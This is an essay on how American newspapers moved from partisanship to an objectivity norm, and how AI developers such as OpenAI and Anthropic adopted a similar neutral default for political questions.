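# Newspaper Objectivity and the Neutral Voice of AI Assistants

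## What objectivity and neutrality mean for a newspaper and for an AI assistant

Objectivity, in American journalism, is the professional rule that reporters separate facts from values, report only the facts and treat the sides of a dispute fairly. Historians call this rule the objectivity norm. For most of the nineteenth century, American newspapers formed a partisan press, openly allied with political parties, and journalists put the norm into words as a professional creed only in the 1920s. About a century later, the companies that build AI assistants (language models such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that answer the public's questions in conversation) chose a similar manner for political subjects. Someone who asks an assistant about gun control will usually get the main positions in an even tone, with no endorsement of any of them. This practice is only a few years old in assistants,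 whereas people have long defended and attacked the newspaper version.

### One rally in two newspapers

Suppose the Democrats of a Northern city hold a rally one evening in October 1884. Four thousand people hear the candidate for Congress speak against the tariff for an hour. The next morning, the Democratic paper calls it a "monster meeting" and prints the speech in full, perhaps after the reporter and the candidate have worked together to improve it. The Republican paper may not mention the rally at all. This rally is invented, but the sociologist Michael Schudson (2001) describes each of these practices in *The objectivity norm in American journalism*. According to Schudson, the omission mattered because there were no opinion polls, so people used the size of a party's rallies to forecast the vote.

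A count of newspaper pages largely supports his account. Hirano and Snyder (2024), in *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of U.S. Newspapers, 1880 to 1980*, searched a large digital archive for phrases such as "Republican rally" and their Democratic counterparts. If R is the number of a paper's pages with a Republican phrase and D the number with a Democratic one, the Republican share is R / (R + D). Between 1880 and 1900, that share averaged 76% in Republican papers and 35% in Democratic papers. Geography might explain some of the gap, since Republican papers tended to be in Republican places, which had more Republican rallies to cover. So Hirano and Snyder also compared papers within the same city, where all had the same rallies to choose from, and still found a gap of 37 percentage points. But the 35% share shows that the average Democratic paper did mention Republican meetings, although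 a page count can't show whether it was reporting on them or mocking them.

Now move the rally to 1936 and give it to a paper with no party. The report might run like this: about four thousand people, by a police estimate, heard the candidate attack the tariff last night; he said that import duties had doubled the price of a winter coat; his Republican opponent called the figure absurd and will speak on Thursday. The monster has gone, and so has the reporter. A textbook of 1935, which Streckfuss (1990), in *Objectivity In Journalism*, quotes, describes reporters as people who keep "themselves and their opinions out of their stories". (This paper is a type, not the average of its day. Hirano and Snyder found that partisan coverage declined almost as much between 1920 and 1980 as in the forty years before.)

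None of these papers needs to contain a false sentence. Schudson points out that partisan journalists generally rejected lying too. The measurable slant of the 1884 papers lay in their adjectives and in what the editors chose to print. The 1936 reader learns about both candidates but still does not know what happened to the price of coats, because nobody looked it up.

### Four things the word covers

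Objectivity can mean at least four things: a method of testing claims, a style of writing, balance between sides, or the absence of a standpoint. Whether the 1936 report counts as objective depends on which meaning we use.

The method came first, at least among intellectuals. Walter Lippmann wrote *Liberty and the News* (1920) just after the First World War, when governments had used the press for propaganda and, in his view, editors had come to put edification ahead of accuracy. His best-known phrase on the subject, "unity of method", is about society as a whole. He meant that people who will never share the same aims can still agree on how to find out what is true. For reporters, his ideal was "objective testimony" and his model was the scientist. He thought a good reporter gives a statement no more credence than it deserves, has a feel for probabilities and knows how much a particular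 fact matters. He also gave readers who cannot check the facts themselves a rough test, which is whether the observer knows the limits of what he saw. He wanted newspapers to document every article and identify whether each item came from a news agency, a reporter or a press bureau. He also wanted independent institutes to analyse government records so that reporters could check what officials told them. The 1936 report is poor work by this standard.

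Streckfuss argues that this was the original sense of the word, and that it rested on the belief that people cannot be unbiased and so need a procedure that does not depend on their being so. His search suggests that few journalists held the idea in that form. The word "objective" does not appear in the codes of ethics of 19 news organisations collected in a 1925 book, and it first came up at the annual meetings of the American Society of Newspaper Editors in 1928, in sessions on fairness and balance. Lippmann and a handful of journalism professors used the word in its rigorous sense, but by the time it reached the textbooks it meant only leaving one's opinions out.

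A style of writing is much easier to teach. In the impersonal voice, the sentences are unemotional, the adjectives are few, and the author stays out of sight, so that statements seem to come from no particular person. This voice doesn't necessarily go with the method. In *Is Objective News Possible?*, the philosopher Carrie Figdor makes a similar point, that a report can be objective without the inverted pyramid, the newspaper habit of putting the most important facts first. The style can also obscure the facts. In *News Journalism and the Principles of Objectivity*, Jagannathan and Morse (2026) give the example of "officer-involved shooting", a phrase American newspapers borrow from police departments. It sounds careful but leaves unclear who shot whom.

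Balance means giving the main sides of a dispute comparable space and care. The 1936 reporter achieved it with one telephone call. Figdor treats pairing an official statement with an opposition statement as one way to produce a nonpartisan report, and not necessarily the best. When the evidence strongly favours one side, this pairing produces false balance, which means presenting the two sides as comparable when they are not.

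The absence of a standpoint is the most ambitious of the four, and critics have attacked it hardest, calling it the "view from nowhere". People can easily confuse it with staying out of party politics, which is a much smaller claim. Jagannathan and Morse want journalists to advance no party's programme, but they regard journalism as a political activity committed to citizens who can hold the powerful to account, so a nonpartisan reporter of this kind still has a standpoint.

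From here on, neutrality means only not favouring any side of a dispute, whatever method produced the answer. Good method and neutrality often go together, but not always. A lazy reporter can be neutral by copying down what both candidates say without checking it. A reporter who does look up the price of coats may find that one candidate was right, and an honest report will then help that candidate.

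Schudson divides objectivity differently, into a moral ideal, a set of reporting and editing practices, and an observable pattern in the writing. People tend to overlook the ideal, which he treats as a norm. By a norm he means an obligation, not merely a common habit. Most people like ice cream, he remarks, but no one thinks that those who don't have failed in a duty. He lists the evidence that would show such a norm is in effect: journalists profess it in speeches and codes, ethnographers can watch them follow it in the newsroom, researchers can measure it in the text, and its adherents resist when someone challenges it.

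### How an assistant comes to have a voice

An assistant's manner on political questions has several sources, which enter at different stages.

The first stage is training on text. A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. The developer feeds it an enormous amount of writing, including news reports, party speeches, encyclopedias and arguments on internet forums, and a training program adjusts the numbers so that the model gives a higher probability to the word, or fragment of a word, that actually comes next. The resulting model predicts text well but has no fixed voice. It will continue the opening of an 1884 editorial in the same vein, whether the editorial is Republican or Democratic.

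Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Staff or contractors write examples of good answers, and further training makes the model's output resemble them. Then raters, who may be people or other models, compare answers to the same question, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Much of the assistant's voice comes from this training. If raters consistently prefer a measured answer about immigration to a fiery one, the model will drift towards measured answers on that subject, even if nobody at the company decided on a policy.

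Large developers decide on policies for how their models should act, and some publish them in a behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Developers use this document to write training examples and grade answers, and sometimes they train the model on the document itself. The model learns from this training rather than executing the document line by line like a program, so how closely its behaviour matches the document can vary.

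After training come two more layers, the system prompt and then the user's request. The system prompt contains instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that the user usually can't see. The developer writes one for its own app, and a business that builds a product on the model can write another.

Default behaviour is what the assistant does when neither the user nor the business has asked for something else. An assistant with a neutral default can therefore still produce a lot of one-sided writing. A student who asks for the strongest case for a higher minimum wage should get a one-sided essay, and a company that sells debate practice can instruct the model to always argue for one party. A user's change lasts for one conversation, and a business's change applies to its own customers. The developer can change the default for everyone, by retraining the model or, much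 faster, by editing a system prompt. It also limits what users and businesses can change. Newspaper readers never had this kind of control. A Democrat in 1884 could buy a different paper, but could not ask the Republican editor for an edition that covered the Democratic rally instead.

The four meanings of objectivity also apply to an AI assistant, whose answers, like news stories, can satisfy some of them and fail others. Jagannathan and Morse illustrate their principles with a news story about a government employment report. The story violates them if the reporter asserts without evidence that the figures prove the government's policies harmful, urges that the opposition get its turn, or calls the figures a "disaster". A user might ask an assistant whether the same report shows that the government is failing. Using the word "disaster" in the answer would be a fault of style, giving the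 opposition's reading four paragraphs and the government's one line would be a fault of balance, and recommending a change of government would be taking a side. The answer could avoid all three and still give the wrong unemployment rate, a fault of method that the reader could not detect from its even tone. To meet Lippmann's standard, the assistant would have to retrieve the agency's figures, reproduce them correctly and state what cannot be settled from them, such as whether the government's policies caused them.

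Schudson's three parts carry over less evenly. The pattern is, if anything, easier to study in an assistant than in a newspaper, because a researcher can ask it the same thousand questions and count how often the pattern appears, though the answers vary from one run to the next. The practices are those of training and instruction, and most of them happen inside companies, where an ethnographer would need permission to observe. The ideal appears in the published specifications. In a newsroom, the person who writes the story can also profess the norm, feel bound by it and argue with an editor over it. Whether a model can hold a norm in that sense is disputed, but the comparison with newspapers requires only that people at the company profess one and that the output more or less conforms to it.

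### Legitimacy and accountability

What entitles a private company to address a mass audience while claiming to be neutral, and who is accountable when it is wrong?

The first half of the question concerns legitimacy, the public's acceptance that an institution is entitled to its influence. The second half concerns accountability, the arrangements that let people identify whoever is responsible for a fault, question them, and make them correct it or compensate for it. An institution can have either without the other. People may trust a source that nobody can hold accountable, or despise a newspaper whose editor is easy to find and sue.

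In 1884, the editors of party newspapers spoke for their party. In the weeks before an election, they commonly printed its list of candidates directly under the paper's name, so openly that Hirano and Snyder could use these lists to classify more than two thousand newspapers. An editor who stops printing the list has to give readers another reason to believe the paper.

One old defence of neutrality was that printers only print what others write. Benjamin Franklin argued in 1731 that printers serve all contending writers who pay them and let truth compete with error. Schudson reads such claims of fairness as a way to shed responsibility for what appeared in the paper. An AI developer can use only part of this defence. The model learned from other people's writing, and users request its answers, but no contending writer composed them.

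Lippmann thought that democracy was insecure as long as a news organisation decided what citizens would know by "private and unexamined standards", however lofty. Publishing an assistant's specification lets people examine its standards, but they remain private in that a company writes them and can rewrite them. Lippmann also wrote that a man who lies in a lawsuit over his neighbour's cow can go to jail, while a man who lies to a million readers about war and peace may face no penalty. Part of the problem was that news passed through a long chain from eyewitness to reader, and he could find no single point in it at which to fix responsibility for the truth. An assistant's chain includes the people who wrote the training text, the raters, the writers of the specification, the business that supplies the system prompt and the user who phrased the question, and a wrong answer can start with any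 of them.

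## Why American newspapers stopped taking sides

American printers were neutral before they became partisan. In his 1731 "Apology for Printers", Franklin offered to print for every writer who paid, but he also insisted that contributions show good taste and refrain from character assassination. Schudson points out that Franklin was making editorial judgements while denying that he made any. The surest way for printers to stay out of disputes was to print little that their neighbours could argue with. In a sample of 1,900 items from Franklin's *Pennsylvania Gazette* from 1728 to 1765, only 34 touched on politics in Philadelphia or Pennsylvania. Colonial papers ran mostly foreign news, much of it from the London press.

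This neutrality was a business precaution, and it lasted only while it was safer than taking sides. After 1765, as the quarrel with Britain grew, neutral printers got into more trouble than partisan ones. In 1787 and 1788, a few papers in Philadelphia, New York and Boston tried to report both sides of the debate over ratifying the Constitution, but its supporters cancelled their subscriptions until the papers gave up. Ten years later the Sedition Act made it a crime to criticise the government, and prosecutors charged as many as one in four editors of opposition papers. The trade had no professional duty of fairness that these printers could appeal to.

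Newspapers also made money by supporting a party. As secretary of state, Thomas Jefferson used department money to pay Philip Freneau to run a newspaper against Jefferson's opponents. Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006), in *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*, call this perhaps the most famous arrangement of its kind. Later in the century, much of the money came through printing contracts. Cities had to publish their new laws in local newspapers, and party politicians on the council chose the papers. Petrova (2009), in *Newspapers and Parties*, cites a Brooklyn law that capped these payments to four official party papers at $100,000, about $1.5 million in 2000 dollars. In exchange, the parties expected obedience. When the *Free Press*, the official Democratic paper in Detroit, refused to support the Democratic candidate for president in 1872, it risked losing its official status, and the editor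 had to raise the money to buy out an owner who disagreed with him.

The penny papers, which newsboys sold on city streets from the 1830s, competed on speed and accuracy. Their editors saw no conflict between accurate reporting and covering only their own party's speeches.

### The pace of the change

Gentzkow and colleagues counted the daily papers of 152 large cities by the political affiliation that newspaper directories listed for them.

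| Year | Independent share of dailies | Independent share of circulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 11% | 26% |
| 1880 | 30% | 53% |
| 1890 | 35% | 51% |
| 1900 | 34% | 42% |
| 1910 | 45% | 52% |
| 1920 | 62% | 73% |

These figures include papers that called themselves "independent Republican" or "independent Democratic". Without them, the share of dailies in 1920 drops to 40%. The share rose in the 1870s and again after 1900, with little change between. The growth came mostly from newly founded papers before 1910, and mostly from old party papers that changed their label in the 1910s. Sources disagree about how long party papers remained the majority nationwide. *Partisan News Before Fox* dates the end of their majority to the 1960s, whereas Hirano and Snyder report that more than half of newspapers were calling themselves some kind of independent by the 1930s.

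A label proves little about what a paper printed, so Gentzkow and colleagues also compared coverage of two scandals, fifty years apart, that embarrassed Republican administrations. In September 1872, the New York *Sun* published a letter suggesting that Congressman Oakes Ames had bribed his colleagues with cheap shares in Crédit Mobilier, the construction company of the Union Pacific Railroad. Of the eight papers in the sample that supported President Ulysses Grant, a Republican, four alluded to the letter but never reported it that month, and the other four reported it about two weeks late. The word "lie" or a synonym appeared an average of 1.6 times in the first two paragraphs of the pro-Grant papers' articles, compared with 0.3 times in Democratic and anti-Grant papers.

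The second scandal began in April 1922, with the news that the government had leased a naval oil reserve at Teapot Dome in Wyoming to a private company. By then the abusive language had gone, and papers used "lie" and the editorial "we" so rarely that the researchers could not compare their use across papers. But Republican papers in Albany, Philadelphia and Waterbury printed nothing about the leases for more than two weeks, and three others reported only one of the eight basic facts.

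So the tone changed before the selection of news did. Hirano and Snyder found the same order over a longer period, though on a limited set of phrases. By the 1930s, Republican and Democratic papers no longer differed much in how they used loaded phrases such as "Republican corruption" and "Democratic ring". The gap in how much each camp wrote about its own party did not close until about 1980. Explaining the calmer tone therefore does not by itself explain why editors began to print news that hurt their own side.

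### The telegraph

A popular explanation for the calmer tone is the telegraph. Words sent by wire cost money, so correspondents cut adjectives. The wire services also sold the same report to papers of both parties, which gave them a reason to leave politics out. In Schudson's summary, the communication theorist James Carey added that a text for the whole country had to drop regional expressions, and that the correspondent who had analysed events became a stringer who relayed facts.

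Shaw (1967), in *News Bias and the Telegraph*, tested the idea in Wisconsin. He sampled 441 issues of English-language dailies from the Octobers of presidential election years between 1852 and 1916, and coded 1,097 stories about the campaigns. He counted a story as biased if its value statements would leave a present-day reader with a good or bad feeling about the candidate. Between 1880 and 1884, the share of stories that came by wire rose from 47.4% to 88.5%, and the share that were biased fell from 42.1% to 3.3%.

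That looks like a very strong effect, but Shaw's figures for the two kinds of story allow a rough check.

| Period | Wire stories judged biased | Other stories judged biased | Wire stories as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1852–1880 | 23.2% | 53.0% | 18% |
| 1884–1916 | 1.4% | 34.7% | 84% |

About 48% of all stories were biased in the earlier period and 7% in the later one. If the mix of stories had changed but each kind had stayed as biased as before, the later figure would have been 28%. The switch to wire copy therefore accounts for about half of the fall.

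Most of the other half comes from the wire stories themselves, which the telegraph explains less well. Shaw noticed that nearly all the wire stories that papers ran word for word were unbiased. The bias came from local editors, who inserted their own remarks or added a partisan paragraph at the beginning or end. After 1880 they mostly stopped. One reason may be that papers were growing from four pages to ten or more, and hard-pressed editors needed copy to fill them. But the supply of neutral copy does not by itself explain why partisan editors no longer wanted to slant it.

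Schudson's main objection is that the early growth in wire news did not reduce bias. Between 1852 and 1880, the wire's share of campaign stories rose from nothing to 47%, and bias rose slightly. Bias then collapsed as the share went from 47% to 89%. If telegraphy imposes a neutral style, the first increase should have reduced bias at least somewhat. This is a good objection, and it cannot be answered with Shaw's data.

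Two of Schudson's other points are weaker. He suggests that 1884 was an odd year because many prominent Republican papers around the country deserted their party's candidate, James Blaine, over his personal honesty. That could explain 1884, but not why bias in Wisconsin stayed below its long-run average in every later election that Shaw studied. Schudson also argues that the renewed rise in bias between 1888 and 1892 is evidence against the telegraph explanation. But the wire's share of stories fell to 65.5% in 1892, its lowest point after 1880, so bias should have risen if Shaw is right.

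Wang's *The Electric Telegraph, News Coverage, and Political Participation* found that, as the telegraph network grew between 1840 and 1852, a connection to Washington led local papers to print more national political news and raised turnout in national elections. But this happened some thirty years before Wisconsin's papers became less partisan, and the party press flourished in between.

Bias fell in local reporters' stories too, so Shaw thought they may have learned to imitate the wire's style, though he left that question to another study. His measure limits the whole argument because he coded only what papers printed, so a paper could pass as unbiased by ignoring the other candidate.

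### Readers and advertisers

Wire news and almost everything else that went into a newspaper became cheaper in these years. The real price of newsprint fell by about four-fifths between 1870 and 1910. Daily circulation in the United States rose from 2.6 million in 1870 to 33 million in 1920. Advertising's share of newspapers' income rose from half in 1880 to 64% in 1910. The commercial explanation is that publishers who could sell to a whole town had a reason to avoid offending readers of either party.

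In 2001, Schudson called this idea widely believed but nowhere justified. Readership was growing so fast that many styles of journalism made money, and he thought strident partisanship was very likely the most profitable. The circulation leaders of the day, William Randolph Hearst's *New York Journal* and Joseph Pulitzer's *New York World*, campaigned vigorously in elections and gained readers by doing so.

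Gentzkow and colleagues set out the commercial argument as a model. Suppose an editor has a story that would hurt his party. Printing it brings in *C* extra readers, each of whom is worth *a* in advertising and costs *c* in paper and ink. Let *θ* be the story's political value, which is negative if the story hurts the paper's side, and let *r* be the weight that the paper gives to politics, whether because a party pays it or because the owner cares. The editor prints the story if

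*C*(*a* − *c*) + *rθ* > 0.

If the story would draw 5,000 extra readers, at a net gain of two cents each, it earns the paper $100, and a party can keep it out by offering $300. In a city where it would draw 20,000 extra readers, it earns $400, and $300 is no longer enough. Larger cities, cheaper newsprint and richer advertisers all raise the amount a party must pay to suppress a story. Unlike the telegraph explanation, this part of the argument directly concerns which stories newspapers print.

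The argument depends on what readers want. Gentzkow and colleagues assume that some people will buy the paper only if it has the story. If many readers bought a party paper because they enjoyed its partisanship, as Schudson believes, a larger market would not necessarily favour restraint.

The model predicts that independent papers do better in larger cities. Gentzkow and colleagues tested this on 148 cities over six census years, tracking each city over time so that permanent differences between cities would not distort the result. When a city's population doubled, the independent papers' share of circulation rose by six or seven percentage points. The sample's total population grew from 7 million to 34 million, which predicts about a third of the actual rise in that share. Much of the rest appears as an increase common to cities of every size, about 36 points by 1920. Gentzkow and colleagues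 presume that advertising and falling costs explain much of this increase, but a national change in politics, or in what journalists believed, would look the same in these data.

Petrova's test measures advertising income more directly. She used the annual directory of the advertising agency N. W. Ayer, which listed each paper's advertising rate, circulation and politics. Her data cover 7,319 papers from 1880 to 1885, most of them far from the big cities. Her measure of profitability is roughly what advertisers in a town paid per reader. Where this was one standard deviation higher, a paper was 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points more likely to be independent, depending on the specification. The pattern also holds when she compares the same newspaper across years. New papers were also more likely to start as independents where advertising was more profitable.

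Something else, such as a change in local taste, may have both raised advertising rates and made readers tired of party papers. Petrova therefore looked for a cause of higher rates that had nothing to do with party politics, and found one in Massachusetts. In the 1870s, a scandal over a patent-medicine advertisement painted on a rock near Niagara Falls set off a wave of local rules on advertising. Limits on outdoor advertising helped newspapers by hurting a competitor, while limits on handing out newspapers and handbills in the street hurt newspapers. Using these rules to predict advertising rates, Petrova again found that profitability made independence more likely. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because one standard deviation adds 44 to 73 points with Boston in the sample but only 6 to 10 points without it. The published article, Petrova (2011), also titled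 *Newspapers and Parties*, reaches the same conclusion about direction.

Schudson objected that the commercial motive for leaving a party lacked justification, and this evidence supplies it. But his claim that partisanship sold well still partly holds. Petrova found that independent papers had larger circulations than party papers among dailies but smaller ones among weeklies, so a country editor who left his party probably did not do so to gain readers. Gentzkow and colleagues found that papers with more readers generally reported more of the facts about Crédit Mobilier, but the *New York Herald* had one of the poorest records despite its enormous circulation. Hirano and Snyder found that growth in a county's population and wealth explains only a small part of the decline in partisan coverage over the full century to 1980.

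Papers independent of a party could also use heated language. The independent New York *Sun*, which broke the Crédit Mobilier story, ran headlines including "The King of Frauds" and "Colossal Bribery". Commercial papers did not necessarily inform their readers better about government, either. Joseph Cannon, a former Speaker of the House, complained in 1927 that the old party correspondents had at least reported what Congress did, while the independent press cared more about "the cut of a Congressman's whiskers".

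### The revolt against party

Petrova's data also contain evidence that party money kept newspapers from becoming independent. County seats, where county governments handed out printing contracts, had fewer independent papers than otherwise similar towns, even though county seats were richer on average and had higher advertising rates. Papers were also less likely to be independent in 1880 and 1884, the presidential election years in her sample, when parties had the most use for them. A weak economy does not explain this, since 1880 was a year of fast economic growth. If parties could keep newspapers loyal, anything that weakened the parties should have led some newspapers to become independent.

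From the 1880s, reformers attacked the political parties. They argued that good citizens should judge candidates and programmes instead of turning out for a side, and they wanted campaigns with more pamphlets and fewer parades. Civil service reform took government jobs out of the control of party bosses, who had used some of them, such as postmaster, to reward loyal editors. Primaries, the direct election of senators and non-partisan city elections came later. Schudson argues that these changes led Americans to see politics as a matter for expertise and rational choice, and that newspapers changed along with their readers.

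Schudson gives special weight to the secret ballot, or "Australian ballot". Before the 1890s, American governments did not print ballots. Each party printed a ticket with its own candidates, and a party worker handed it to the voter near the polls. The voter dropped it in the box without marking it, so even people who could not read could vote. By 1896, states across the country were printing a single ballot with all the candidates, which the voter marked in private. In Schudson's view, millions of people were now acting out a model of impartial judgement. Hirano and Snyder note that the candidate lists in party papers had also helped readers recognise a valid party ticket, a service the new ballot made unnecessary.

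The spread of the new ballot matches the decline of the partisan press only loosely. As the ballot took over in the 1890s, the independent share of big-city dailies did not rise, and independent papers' share of circulation fell from 51% to 42%. The large increase came in the 1910s, at the height of the Progressive movement, which suggests that general distrust of party mattered more than any one law. Hirano and Snyder also found no sharp break around the election of 1896, which some historians treat as the turning point. They tested two political measures, a county's party balance and how much its vote swung. Each explains little of the decline on its own, but together with the economic measures they account for a noticeable share. The political measures are crude proxies for the strength of a party organisation, so the true share could be larger.

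### How the habit became a rule

Cheap wire copy, advertising and weaker parties help to explain why newspapers stopped taking sides, but not why journalists came to think that taking sides was wrong. Schudson raises this objection to both the technological and the commercial accounts, since nobody would have needed to preach neutral reporting if the telegraph or the profit motive had made it inevitable.

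When Adolph Ochs took over *The New York Times* in 1896, he made the best-known early promise of impartiality, to give the news "without fear or favor, regardless of any party, sect or interest involved". According to Schudson, popular histories quote this sentence but invariably leave out the next paragraph, in which Ochs committed the paper to sound money, tariff reform, low taxes and limited government. That year he and his top editors marched in a parade for the "Gold Democrats", who were running their own presidential ticket. The two paragraphs do not strictly contradict each other, because a paper can report impartially and still have opinions on its editorial page. But Ochs was making an owner's promise about his product, and reporters did not yet hold themselves to impartiality as a duty.

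Reporters first had to become a group with a sense of its own worth. In the late nineteenth century they acquired their own clubs and lore, and the craft of interviewing, which party hacks had not needed. But Schudson dates the moral rule of objectivity to the 1920s, and to explain it he names four conditions under which a group puts its habits into words as obligations.

Two of them concern solidarity, and he calls them Durkheimian after the sociologist Émile Durkheim. People state their group's rules at ceremonies, such as annual meetings, award dinners and funerals, because someone has to give a speech about what the group stands for. They also state them when they encounter a rival group, because the rules then show who belongs. The other two concern control, and he calls them Weberian after Max Weber. An institution that trains newcomers in batches needs rules that a teacher can state.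 Superiors also want rules that bind their subordinates, although they would rather keep their own discretion.

In 1923, newspaper editors formally adopted the Canons of Journalism at the opening convention of their first national association, the newly formed American Society of Newspaper Editors. The canon on impartiality reads, "News reports should be free from opinion or bias of any kind."

Journalists' rivals were publicity agents. During the First World War, President Wilson's government had used public relations to win Americans' support for the war, and the techniques remained in use afterward. One critic counted nearly a thousand "bureaus of propaganda" in Washington by 1920, and journalists told one another that press agents had inspired half or more of the stories even in *The New York Times*. Don Seitz, a New York newspaper editor, had drawn up a list of 1,400 press agents before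 the war and urged publishers to take nothing from any of them. By 1926 he was complaining that Columbia University's journalism school produced more "of these parasites" than reporters. It was hard to keep the two occupations separate because so many people moved between them. Three-quarters of some 600 public relations agents surveyed in 1947 had been newspaper journalists. Reporters who were proud of their independence from the political parties now needed a way to show that they were not press agents.

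Training had moved into classrooms by then. Pulitzer had endowed the Columbia school, which opened in 1913, to make journalism a learned profession. Schudson remarks that rules taught this way tend to be too rigid, and that students over-learn them. That may be partly why so little of Lippmann's method survived in the textbooks.

Editors who ran large staffs could use the rule to control junior reporters. As evidence, Schudson notes that foreign correspondents, whom editors could not watch or easily correct, had more freedom to offer judgements. In the 1930s, publishers used the rule against the Newspaper Guild, the new reporters' union, by asking how a reporter who joined it could be objective. In Schudson's view, publishers had done little to invent the rule, but they had good reason to promote it once it existed.

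Some of these conditions explain the change better than others. Large staffs and bosses who wanted obedience were not new in 1923, since the *New York World* already employed 1,200 people in 1895, when it was still campaigning noisily. The editors' association, the schools and, above all, the publicity agents were new. Schudson admits that all four conditions explain why journalists wanted a rule but not why they chose objectivity, since a rule of loyalty to a cause or of literary excellence could have served the same purposes. For that he falls back on the surrounding culture, in which science had enormous prestige and educated people regarded party loyalty as a relic.

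A comparison with law gives this cultural part of the argument some independent support. Anderson (2017), in *Knowledge, Expertise, and Professional Practice in the Sociology of Michael Schudson*, revisits Schudson's doctoral dissertation, which compared journalism with law. American lawyers changed their understanding of objectivity similarly at about the same time, in the 1920s. Lawyers did not depend on the telegraph or on selling advertising to readers of both parties, so Anderson concludes that the cause must lie at least partly elsewhere. Two professions are a small sample, and lawyers may have had reasons of their own, but the parallel is some evidence against explaining the change by technology or the market alone.

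### Why Europe differed

Europe is another test of these explanations, since it also had telegraph lines and newspapers that depended on sales, but its journalists adopted the objectivity norm later and with less fervour. Schudson argues that the pressures behind the American norm were weaker there. Public relations was a smaller business, so journalists had less need to distance themselves from it. European reformers could take a fairly independent civil service for granted and didn't have to fight party bosses to build one, so hostility to parties never became as strong a creed.

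European journalists also had a different idea of what would raise their standing. Many saw themselves as writers and political thinkers, and having to keep their views to themselves would have been a step down. In France, literary men dominated the press, and papers separated fact from comment much less carefully. American reporters saw themselves more as labourers who needed higher status, and modelling their work on a scientific profession offered a way to gain it. Britain fell somewhere between. Its press became centred on facts in the mid-nineteenth century, as the American press did, but British reporters began to accept the interview only after 1900, often under American influence.

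These contrasts are plausible, but they were made in hindsight and Schudson does not measure them. The difference in outcome is better documented. Schudson cites a survey by the communication researcher Wolfgang Donsbach, which found that only a sixth of American journalists who mainly reported or edited also wrote some commentary. The figure was over 60% for German journalists and about half for Italian and British journalists.

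## Why AI developers chose a neutral default

American newspapers wrote down a rule of impartiality about half a century after dropping their party labels. OpenAI published its rule about a year and a half after releasing ChatGPT. AI developers had no partisan past to leave behind, but the motives historians propose for newspaper publishers may still apply to them. We can check those motives against what the companies wrote and when.

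### What the companies wrote

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) lists ten default behaviours for its models, two of which concern neutrality: "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". OpenAI illustrated the second with a user who believes the Earth is flat. The model should then mention the scientific consensus that the Earth is roughly a sphere. If the user insists, the ideal reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that the model isn't there to persuade anyone. Another reply, which refused to endorse the claim and called it a misconception, was accurate, but OpenAI marked it as worse. The company was evidently unsure about the second principle, since it asked for comments on it in particular and acknowledged the risk of reinforcing misinformation.

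In January 2025, OpenAI deleted a call for models to be "politically unbiased by default" from its "economic blueprint", a policy paper on AI in the United States, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025). The company briefly seemed to be backing away from neutrality, but a spokesperson said that OpenAI was streamlining the paper and that its other documents still stressed objectivity.

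OpenAI's later publications support the spokesperson. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) described a revised Spec in which models default to objectivity and avoid steering users with an agenda. *Intellectual freedom by design* (July 2025) used the phrase "objective by default". In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), OpenAI promised no political bias "in any direction".

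In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI (2025) replaced the rule about changing minds with "Don't have an agenda", and counted leaving out certain viewpoints or refusing to discuss a controversial topic as ways of steering the user. OpenAI now used the flat Earth as an example of a factual question, on which the model should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. This is closer to Lippmann's idea of testing claims than the 2024 approach of politely backing off. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally give context without taking a stance, though it should state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

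OpenAI treats this default as firmer than most. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a model may adjust its tone or formatting in response to hints in the conversation, but should give up objectivity only when someone explicitly tells it to.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Objectivity is not one of the five, but it remains the default. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model can take a side when asked and should otherwise approach questions objectively. She also quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts line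 by line. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he judges them similar in philosophy and practice, and finds that users can still explicitly override principles like objectivity.

Other developers have settled on similar defaults. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic compares the model's position on divisive subjects to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people of all views and keeps quiet about their own. Anthropic wants Claude to present contested questions even-handedly and not volunteer opinions on them. If a user asks for its opinion, Claude may acknowledge having one and still decline to give it. This reticence applies only to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and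 thinks the October revision widened the gap. Still, the two approaches lead to much the same default on political subjects.

Google's guidance for its Gemini app also favours several viewpoints on contested political topics unless the user asks for one. In 2024 Google went further and stopped Gemini from answering many election questions, which resembles Franklin's caution as a printer. Meta presented neutrality as a way to correct political bias. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated subjects because of the text available on the internet, and that it aimed for a model that could explain both sides.

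### Trust, autonomy and a product for everyone

OpenAI gives three main reasons for its default, one of which is trust. In an October 2025 post, it argued that people use ChatGPT to learn, and that this works only if they trust it to be objective. The argument is plausible, but the post offered no evidence that people trust a neutral assistant more than one that states its opinions. The post also described months of work on a test for political bias, which suggests that OpenAI cares about being neutral, or about being able to show that it is, but not why it cares.

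Another reason is the user's autonomy. OpenAI calls forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity", and wants the model to support users' explorations without influencing their conclusions. The design fits this reason fairly well, since users can ask for a one-sided case and OpenAI treats a refusal to discuss politics as a fault, which would be odd if it only wanted to avoid trouble. In 2026 OpenAI also raised a concern about its own power, arguing that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

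But autonomy alone does not require a neutral default. An assistant that told new users its politics, or asked them to pick a viewpoint, might respect their autonomy just as much. OpenAI also can't avoid moral judgement altogether, since someone had to decide that the assistant should be neutral on euthanasia but not on slavery.

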